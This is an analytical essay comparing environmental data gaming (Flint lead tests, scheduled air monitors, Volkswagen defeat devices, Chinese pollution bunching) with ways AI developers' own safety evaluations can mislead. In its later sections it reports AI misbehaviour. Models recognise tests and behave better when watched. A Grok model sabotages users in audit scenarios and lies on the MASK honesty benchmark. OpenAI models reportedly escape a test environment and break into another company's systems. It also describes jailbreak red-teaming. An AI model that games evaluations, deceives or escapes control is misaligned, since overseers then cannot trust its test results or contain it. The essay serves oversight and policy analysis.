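In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. The river water corroded the city's pipes, and lead from them got into the tap water. Langkjær-Bain's *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* describes how residents and outside scientists proved this while officials insisted that the water was safe.

The officials relied on a federal test. A water system has to sample taps in the homes most at risk and calculate the 90th percentile of the lead readings. If the result is above 15 parts per billion (ppb), the system must warn the public, treat the water to reduce corrosion and possibly replace pipes. The Code of Federal Regulations (1996) sets out the calculation:

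1. Rank all the samples from the lowest reading to the highest.
2. Multiply the number of samples by 0.9.
3. Take the reading at that rank.

With 100 samples, the 90th percentile is the 90th lowest reading, so a system passes if no more than ten samples are above 15 ppb.

Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015. Multiplying 71 by 0.9 gives 63.9, so the relevant reading is the 64th. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017), an article from a statistical software company, lists all 71 readings. The highest 11 were:

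| Rank | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead (ppb) | 10 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 29 | 43 | 43 | 104 |

The 90th percentile was therefore 18 ppb, and Flint had failed. But the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, the state regulator, told the city to remove the samples that read 20 and 104 ppb. That left 69 samples, and 0.9 times 69 is 62.1, so the 90th percentile became the 62nd reading, 11 ppb. The City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) gave residents this figure that September and told them the city was meeting state and federal guidelines. Langkjær-Bain gives slightly different percentiles, almost 19 ppb before and 12 after, because statisticians handle fractional ranks in several ways. The usual methods all put Flint above the limit with 71 samples and below it with 69.

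The result changed easily because a percentile depends on how many samples are high and hardly at all on how high they are. Eight of the 71 samples (11.3%) were above 15 ppb before the exclusions, and six of 69 (8.7%) were afterward. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) gives a percentile of 15.5 ppb, still a failure, if only one high sample is removed. That figure is the midpoint between the 63rd and 64th readings. The federal method as written uses the 63rd reading (0.9 times 70), which was 13 ppb, so one exclusion would have been enough to pass.

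### The reasons for the exclusions

The state gave a reason for each exclusion. The 104 ppb sample came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, whose children had fallen ill, and the state said her house did not qualify because it had a water filter. The 20 ppb sample came from a business rather than a home. The state denied altering the test. Its position had some basis in the rules, which are meant to measure a particular kind of high-risk home. The current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, explicitly limit the calculation to samples "eligible for inclusion".

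There are two strong objections. First, a filter should lower the amount of lead, so a very high reading from a filtered tap is a reason for more concern. Second, some of the low readings might also have come from homes with filters, businesses or buildings without lead pipes, as Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), pointed out. City officials later admitted that they did not know which homes had lead pipes, so they could not have applied the eligibility rules properly to all 71 samples. If staff look for defects only in unfavourable samples, they can lower the result even when every defect they find is real.

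Flint's sampling instructions probably lowered the lead readings as well. Residents had to run the tap for five minutes before leaving the water to stand, which can wash out water that has been sitting in a lead pipe. New York City stopped a similar practice in its schools, and in the first third of schools retested, the share of outlets above 15 ppb rose about ninefold from 1%. Flint also supplied narrow-mouthed bottles that residents could fill only from a gently running tap, which may dislodge less lead.

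Researchers at Virginia Tech later sent 300 test kits to Flint residents and got 271 back. The 90th percentile lead level in those samples was 26.8 ppb. The participants were volunteers, many of them already worried about their water, so their homes may have had worse water than average. But the researchers had no list of lead pipes, so they could not target the homes most at risk the way the federal test requires.

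An AI developer can also improve a reported result by choosing which runs of an evaluation count as valid. It is reasonable to discard a run that failed because a software tool crashed. But if staff check for such faults only in runs where the model did something dangerous, they will discard only dangerous runs, and the published rate of dangerous behavior will be too low. A regulator could guard against this by requiring developers to set the grounds for exclusion in advance, apply them to every run, and report the result with and without the excluded runs.

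### Cleaner air on monitored days

A company can select which existing measurements to report. If a polluter knows when a measurement will be taken, it can also improve the measurement itself by polluting less that day.

US counties must keep particulate pollution, tiny particles in the air, below national limits. A county that fails can face costly controls on its factories and lose federal approval for highway projects. Many of the monitors that check compliance do not run every day, because staff have to collect and analyse each filter by hand. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of them ran one day in six, on dates the EPA published before the year began.

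*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to estimate particle pollution around 1,193 sites monitored one day in six, on both monitored and unmonitored days. Weather and traffic do not follow the EPA's six-day cycle, so pollution should have been the same, on average, on all six days. It was roughly equal on the five unmonitored days but 1.6% lower on the monitored day.

Several checks support the explanation that people were responding to the schedule:

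- There was no gap around sites that measured pollution every day.
- There was none around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same calendar but had no limit to enforce.
- When 490 one-day-in-six sites closed permanently, the gap around them disappeared.

After those closures, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days. The air was cleaner on monitored days, but the readings understated pollution on the other five.

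The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it includes many places and months in which nobody had much reason to act. Zou found a gap of more than 7% in counties where pollution had been above the annual limit the month before, and no gap where pollution was far below the limit.

It is less clear who was responsible. Factories rarely see the previous month's readings, and in a county with many polluters they would have had to coordinate. Zou therefore suspected that local governments played a part. They were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. That increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain at most part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood product makers, which often run below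 full capacity and can change their output from day to day.

Zou found no significant gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days at sites that ran one day in three, and suggested that doubling the frequency of monitoring might greatly reduce gaming. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) casts doubt on this. It found that from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at one-day-in-three sites, while the result for one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive. The disagreement is unresolved. The two studies covered different years and used different data, and the inspector general's estimates came from a model that drew partly on readings from ground monitors, so they were less independent of those monitors than Zou's satellite measure.

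The inspector general also found a 4% gap at sites meant to run daily, where the days off are unscheduled. Local agencies choose when to do maintenance, and a valid result generally requires readings for only 75% of scheduled days. An agency could therefore plan maintenance for a day when it expected bad air, though the evaluation found no proof that any had done so. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a method for detecting this behaviour. They used local governments' air quality alerts to identify days when officials expected pollution, then looked for missing readings on those days.

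The EPA agreed to share the schedule only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to screen sites regularly for suspicious gaps. Keeping the dates from factories should help, but state and local agencies, which are accountable for the results, will still know them.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

The air monitors ran on a published calendar, but Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test from the way the car was running. In the test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's engine software tracked signals such as steering, speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the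 lungs. Such software is called a defeat device and is illegal in the United States. The laboratory readings were accurate, but only for engine settings that the cars rarely used on the road.

In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on California roads. The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another also far exceeded it, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving conditions could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

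Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that their emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions, the company admitted using a defeat device. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Zou compares the air-monitoring results to this kind of cheating because in both cases pollution fell below its normal level only during measurement. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this, however accurate the instruments. Investigators had to measure pollution under conditions the polluter did not expect. AI developers may face the same problem without intending to cheat, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the two.

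### Clusters just inside a limit

Gaming can also show up in the reported numbers. If many reports fall just within a limit and few fall just beyond it, someone may have been adjusting them. Economists call this clustering "bunching".

From 2001 to 2010, China's central government judged city officials partly on their city's number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. A city got full marks for air quality if enough days qualified, at one stage 85% of the year. Officials measured and reported the pollution themselves, and a good environmental record could help their careers. A small adjustment on a day when the index would have been 102 was therefore valuable and hard to notice.

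Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily pollution data from the government. They tested each city's readings for coarse particles, the pollutant that caused most of the days above the limit. Their method, which the economist Justin McCrary developed in 2008, has three steps:

1. Sort about ten years of daily readings into narrow bands and count the days in each.
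2. Fit one smooth curve to the counts below the limit and another to those above it.
3. Compare the heights of the two curves where they meet the limit.

The test statistic is

$$\theta = \ln f_{+} - \ln f_{-}$$

where $f_{-}$ is the height of the curve just below the limit and $f_{+}$ its height just above. With honest data, $\theta$ should be close to zero. If it is negative by more than chance would explain, the city reported too many days just inside the limit.

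The test relies on cities being unable to control their air precisely. A mayor can close factories for a week, which may produce a broad cluster of days below the limit. But the weather still moves each day's reading up or down, so the number of days at each reading should change gradually across the limit rather than drop suddenly there.

Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious break in 61 cities, or 55% of those tested. The readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day counted as a blue-sky day, showed no such pattern. In a separate analysis, they found that suspicious reports were more likely on clear days with little wind. Residents are less likely to notice an understated reading when the air is clear.

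### What the test can prove

A break at the limit is evidence that somebody influenced the results after seeing how close they were to it. It doesn't show which days were altered, who was responsible, or whether the readings were invented or selectively reported. A daily average for coarse particles needed only 12 valid hours, so a city could have discarded its dirtiest hours by blaming faulty equipment, and the test would flag this in the same way as an invented number. Ghanem and Zhang therefore describe their findings as "suggestive evidence of manipulation".

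The test can also flag cities that report honestly. At the 5% significance level that Ghanem and Zhang used, five or six of 111 honest cities would fail by chance, far fewer than the 61 that did. The formula that converts pollution into index points also changes at certain values, which can create breaks in honestly reported data. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by testing the underlying pollution readings.

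Rounding can also make results cluster at a limit without any manipulation. If a water system rounds its lead results to the nearest whole number, readings of 14.6 and 15.4 ppb both become 15, which is the limit. Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* that the usual tests for manipulation assume no rounding, and they developed a method that separates rounding from manipulation.

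Results can also bunch just inside a limit without any misreporting, because some companies can control them precisely. A factory that can finely adjust its treatment equipment may aim just inside its permit limit and report the result truthfully. An AI developer could similarly keep adding safeguards until a test result falls within its own threshold, then stop. The regulator might still want to know how small the margin was.

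The test also misses some manipulation. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole curve would shift and there would be no break at the limit.

A reliable test needs many reports, because only those close to the limit are informative. Suppose a city files 3,650 daily reports and 365 of them fall in a narrow band around the limit. If roughly half of those should fall on each side, chance would put 205 or more on the permitted side only about 1% of the time. If a company instead files one report a year for ten years and two fall close to the limit, both would land on the permitted side by chance a quarter of the time.

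The method is almost useless for current AI safety reports because each developer releases only a few major models a year. Pooling reports from several developers would help only if they all measured the same thing against the same limit, as American water systems do.

### How often self-reported environmental data are wrong

Nobody has established a general error rate, and each available estimate covers only one kind of problem. In *Turning a Blind Eye?*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018) estimated that, on average, about 3.1% of the blue-sky days reported by 111 Chinese cities were false, or 8.5 days per city each year. The estimate counts only days just above the pollution limit that cities reported as just below it, so larger falsifications would be additional.

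The EPA Office of Inspector General found that at 151 of 423 American air-monitoring sites with intermittent schedules (35.7%), the air was significantly worse on average on days when the monitors were off. The same was true of 3.6% of daily sites. These shares do not measure how many sites people gamed, because at some other sites the air was better on days off. Of the 173 sites with worse air on days off, 31 would have gone from meeting the national limits to failing them if the evaluators had counted the difference. An earlier internal EPA analysis of missing readings found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were missing a larger share on high-pollution days than on other days, but it found no such tendency across the network as a whole.

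Andarge and colleagues examined lead reports from American water systems between 2011 and 2020. Before the Flint water crisis became a national scandal in 2016, about 3% of medium-sized systems and 0.5% of small ones reported a suspicious figure exactly at a federal threshold, according to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*. After the scandal, these reports almost disappeared. Those from small systems had been concentrated in Alabama.

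These percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single rate. The lead study would also miss a system that passed by testing the wrong homes, and Flint's own figure of 11 ppb was well below the 15 ppb limit. A more direct estimate requires measuring the same pollution again, as researchers did at factories in Gujarat, India.

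## How a developer's own safety evaluations can mislead

Repeating an AI evaluation takes little more than computing time, whereas measuring a factory's emissions again requires a visit with instruments. But two honest testers can get different scores from the same model, because a score depends on the model's settings, the tools and time it has, and the rules for grading its answers. The developer makes all of these choices. It also decides what the score means and can rewrite the framework that sets the consequences of that score.

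In 2025 and 2026, critics disputed decisions of this kind at xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Brittney Gallagher, describes all four disputes. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and made some of the accusations, so the companies' documents are stronger evidence where they cover the same events.

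### Which version the developer tests

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Because safety tests take time, staff often run some of them on a checkpoint from shortly before release. According to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI tested the released version of this coding model for honesty but a "near-release" version for dangerous knowledge. Before OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests, but with earlier models behind the filter. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly".

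Both companies disclosed the mismatch, and the last weeks of training may well change little, but readers cannot check this without results for both versions.

Google's dispute concerns a bigger gap between what the company tested and what it released. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons at greater length. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed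 the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro during that week.

She may be right, but the scores don't prove it, because a mode that reasons for longer should beat ordinary Gemini 3 Pro even if both use the same model. Google's first reply is weak because its promise depends on performance, whichever model produces it. If longer reasoning more than doubles a model's score on puzzles, it might also improve the model's answers about weapons, and tests of the ordinary mode would miss the improvement. The additional evaluations could settle the matter, but only for people who can see the results.

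### How hard the testers try

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks them or that the testers failed to draw them out. Refusals can lower a score in this second way. OpenAI gives its models a quiz on the hard-to-find practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons. GPT-5.2-thinking, one of its earlier models, appeared to do worse on the quiz than similar models, but it had declined to answer 30% of the questions fully. OpenAI therefore counts a refusal as a success when it judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer that counted refusals as wrong answers would make its model appear less dangerous, even though anyone who got past the refusals would find the same abilities.

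The number of attempts matters as well. Testers often report "pass@k", the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a hacking puzzle in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI reported this second measure, called pass@12, for one set of hacking puzzles. For CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, it reported the success rate of single attempts because it wanted to measure consistency. Both choices are defensible, but a model would reach a 50% threshold much more easily under pass@12.

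OpenAI also ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges, because it had technical trouble setting up the rest. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those. Its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77% to about 92%, depending on how many of the other six it solved. The omission made little difference, since OpenAI judged the result high enough to trigger safeguards anyway. For a model closer to the threshold, six missing challenges could decide the outcome, as two missing samples did in Flint.

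Outside testers found some abilities only after long effort. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) observed that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. A one-hour test would have missed these. The testers' skill matters too. Britain's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to write a single message that got forbidden hacking help from the model. With up to 200 attempts per request, the message worked on 78% of the forbidden requests in a test set. OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for such messages and found six that worked on every sample request. The two efforts used different success criteria, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled testers succeeded sooner.

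### Which runs the developer reports

A model's score usually varies between runs of the same test because its answers are partly random. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous behaviour. A model's true score, the average over very many runs, is 52, and scores from single runs follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2. The model should fail, but because 50 is one standard deviation below 52, it will pass on about 16% of single runs.

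If the developer runs the test $n$ times and reports only the best result, the model passes unless every run fails. The chance of passing is

$$1 - 0.84^{\,n}$$

| Independent runs | Chance that the best one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If the developer runs the evaluation ten times and reports only the best score, the model passes about 82% of the time, even though no individual score is false. If the developer reported the average of the ten, the model would pass less than once in a thousand tries, because averaging cancels most of the random variation. A regulator who learns only the final score can't tell whether it came from a single run or was the best of ten.

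A developer could select scores like this without meaning to, for example by testing ten checkpoints and releasing the one that scores best. This is a sensible way to choose a model if the checkpoints really differ, but part of the chosen checkpoint's lead will be luck. The developer can correct for this with little effort by testing that checkpoint again and reporting the new score.

The best evidence of such selection comes from a ranking of model quality, where companies want high scores. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about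 100 points. On the site's scale, voters would prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. The researchers then submitted variants to the real site and found that testing more than one raised the highest score even when the models were identical or nearly so.

Safety reports often leave room for developers to repeat a test until a model passes. This evidence does not show that developers do so, but it does show that several large companies used a similar opportunity when a ranking was at stake. OpenAI stated how many attempts it made in its hacking tests, but xAI did not say how many times it ran the honesty test on which its best-known limit depended.

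### xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty

On 20 August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself an unusually clear rule. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester does three things with each question:

1. Put the model in a situation that rewards lying. For example, it might have to write as the press officer of a company with something to hide.
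2. Ask about the same fact separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes.
3. Compare the two answers.

An answer counts as a lie only if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, so evasive answers don't count. This made xAI's limit lax, because it would have let the company release a model that told outright lies on 49% of the questions.

The model card for Grok Code Fast 1, dated six days later, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The framework contained no exception for coding models. In the same card, xAI explained that it had run the honesty test because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that a coding model acts on a computer with less supervision,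 so its dishonesty could matter more.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out the breach, and The Information reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025). xAI has offered no defence beyond the explanation in its card. But Stein-Perlman's group also saw little value in the limit itself. Its post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. If so, the breach is better evidence of how xAI treated its commitments than of how dangerous the model was. The breach was not illegal, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

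xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported dishonesty rates of 49% when the model reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not. The higher rate looks suspicious because it is one point below the 50% limit, but it does not prove gaming. Some honest scores will fall there, and a single score cannot show whether results cluster just below the limit. xAI also had less reason than most companies to adjust the number, because it had already released a model that was far over the limit. The previous main model, Grok 4, had scored 43%, so the published scores had risen towards the limit from below.

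The 49% isn't good evidence that Grok 4.1 met the limit, either. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true rate could have been from 46% to 52%. xAI published no margin of error. The reasoning setting matters even more for some models. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. That model meets the limit only with reasoning on, and the framework did not specify which setting counts.

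In the same model card for Grok 4.1, xAI corrected an error in its earlier cards. Its test of whether models refuse harmful requests included prompts in six languages, but staff had discovered that the earlier results covered only the English ones. xAI volunteered this correction, and outsiders could not have found the error from the published rates.

### How OpenAI read its own threshold

OpenAI's dispute is about what its rule required, whereas in xAI's case a score broke a clear rule. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed all three hacking tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs. OpenAI considers those results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could have argued for a lower one. It chose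 the High rating because it couldn't rule out the capability, and it added safeguards against criminal misuse.

The dispute concerns a different set of safeguards, meant to protect against a model misbehaving inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The Midas Project claimed that the framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting them in place. OpenAI answered that they were needed only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. In a system card note, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", conceded that it could be read as the critics had read it, and promised to clarify it in later versions.

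According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

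OpenAI's reading of the framework may be the intended one, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI announced it in the same document as the release, when the other reading would have meant delaying the model or admitting a breach. The reading also made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line tasks. When it updated the framework in 2025, it had listed long-range autonomy among the areas where it was still developing tests. CAISI observed tens of hours of productive work, which suggests autonomy, though experts may have guided the model during that time.

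OpenAI had no good test for the ability, found no evidence of it, and treated that lack of evidence as grounds for leaving the safeguards out. It could have applied the same caution as it did to hacking ability, where "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI did monitor its internal use of the model, but the monitoring worked after the fact, and the company acknowledged that it would not have been adequate as an internal safeguard of the kind in dispute.

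The question came up again in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had operated independently for days. That would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading, but it concerns later models and doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

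Critics asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought they had, on a plain reading of the definition, but he saw how OpenAI might disagree. The definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer directly but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers.

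A few weeks later, OpenAI reported a finding that went against its commercial interest. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and began preparing a new version of the framework. A developer can therefore report bad news about its own models, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI would have reached the same judgement without a public incident the month before.

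### Rewriting the framework

A developer can also change a threshold it finds inconvenient. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with SB 53, kept the company's 50% limit, so the limit had legal force from January 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, replaced the limit with a promise to judge whether risks are "acceptable", with "appropriate safety margins" but no number.

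xAI changed the test as well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. The figure beside it for the older Grok 4 was 43%, the same as on the original test. If xAI copied that number instead of retesting Grok 4, the apparent improvement compares two different tests. By the time of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, the test had become "MASK-Rectified", and it no longer counted an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9% and its predecessor 0.67%.

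The new grading rule is reasonable, because an actor who reads out a false line isn't lying. But the reported rate fell from 49% to about 1% in less than a year, and nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the fall came from the grading change rather than from more honest models. An electricity regulator that changed the definition of a power cut would normally recalculate earlier years on the new basis. xAI could do the same by running its older models through the new test.

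Anthropic's changes affected more important commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy promised that if a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would apply a given safeguard or pause. According to Gallagher, the company did not submit this policy under SB 53, so these detailed promises stayed voluntary. Shortly before the act took effect, it published a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause when it could not meet its own safety conditions.

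A developer may have a legitimate reason to write a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is separate from its Preparedness Framework and uses the vocabulary of the new laws, which define risks and incidents in their own way. But if the detailed commitments appear only in the voluntary document, a state can enforce only the less detailed legal one.

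Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company weakened its voluntary policy because it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Legal risk doesn't explain the change, since the company had filed a different policy under the law.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said one reason for changing it was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", in an account quoted by Gallagher. The people who judged the test results knew that finding a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

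His description of the pressure is good evidence, because he was in a position to know and it does not flatter the company. His assurance about the results deserves less weight, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether the pressure swayed them, particularly in borderline cases where either answer would have been reasonable. But no document or witness contradicts him, whereas at Edison several employees described managers who encouraged them to cheat.

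Karnofsky's account also suggests an argument for the new policy. The more serious the consequences of a bad result, the stronger the temptation to avoid finding one, just as a utility has more reason to exclude a storm from its outage figures when more money depends on each minute. Milder consequences might therefore lead to more candid assessments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz offers some support for this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He was surprised by how much the company's August 2026 report disclosed voluntarily, some of it alarming.

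Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic had reworded its thresholds. The threshold for new biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways that a model might help. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a leading developer to amend a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a threshold as crossed if a model is plainly dangerous but technically falls short of it. If he is right, the public is relying on the company's judgement at the time of release, and can learn little from the published thresholds about what the company will do.

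### Models that recognise a test

The distortions described so far depend on decisions by the developer's staff, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a result even if the staff do everything properly. Models learn from text that includes discussions of AI safety tests, and test scenarios often contain clues such as invented company names or an implausibly easy chance to misbehave. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on a test of dangerous skills. It can learn to recognise tests during training without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test.

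Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of ordinary situations, but it recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 5%. More testing will narrow the margin of error around 5% but won't bring the estimate closer to 10%, because the error is the same each time.

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning or answer mentions that the situation looks like a test. In the model card for Grok 4.20, xAI reported a rate of 9% across its automated audits, in which one AI system builds scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour from another. The rates for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 were 10% and 8%. The company called this "low but non-negligible" and cautioned that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

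That caution matters more than the 9%. In the same audits, Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the sabotage scenarios. If it had mentioned the test in 9% of those runs and behaved well in them only because it recognised the test, its rate in the remaining runs would be a little over 15%, hardly different. But if it had silently recognised half of the scenarios as tests and behaved well in those, its rate in the other half would be 28%. xAI can't tell which of these is closer to the truth by counting the runs in which the model mentions the test.

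METR, an outside research organisation, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's main disagreement was over how likely the company's alignment assessment was to catch harmful tendencies. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it was being tested, had weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A report written before release can't include that evidence.

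In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks this understates the problem in the most important case, when a model has dangerous aims. If such a model recognized a test, it would have a reason to behave well until the test was over, so the tests may miss the models they are meant to find. They may still work for most models, because a harmless model that recognizes a test has nothing to hide and its results stay accurate.

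Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, and xAI reworked its audits for this purpose. Progress is hard to judge, however, because when models say less often that they are being tested, it could mean that the tests have become more convincing or that the models have stopped mentioning what they notice. Because of evaluation awareness, a developer can also describe its tests truthfully, publish every run and still give regulators a false picture, which a law against misleading statements does nothing to prevent.

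### Where the comparison with utilities fails

The history of utilities is a good guide to how staff behave when a number has consequences, but a poorer guide to what a regulator can do about it, because AI safety has no common unit like minutes without power. A dishonesty rate on MASK, a pass@12 on hacking puzzles and an expert's opinion on autonomy can't be put on the same scale, and even two companies that run the same test may use different settings. Nobody has established how much expected harm, in lives or dollars, corresponds to ten more points on any of these measures. A regulator who found that Southern Water had misreported how many of its works were failing could correct the number and recalculate the penalty, but for an AI evaluation there may be no agreed correct number.

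Regulators also have few companies to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve, and only some of them train the most advanced models. A developer files only a handful of reports, each about a different model, so regulators can't easily learn what a normal result looks like.

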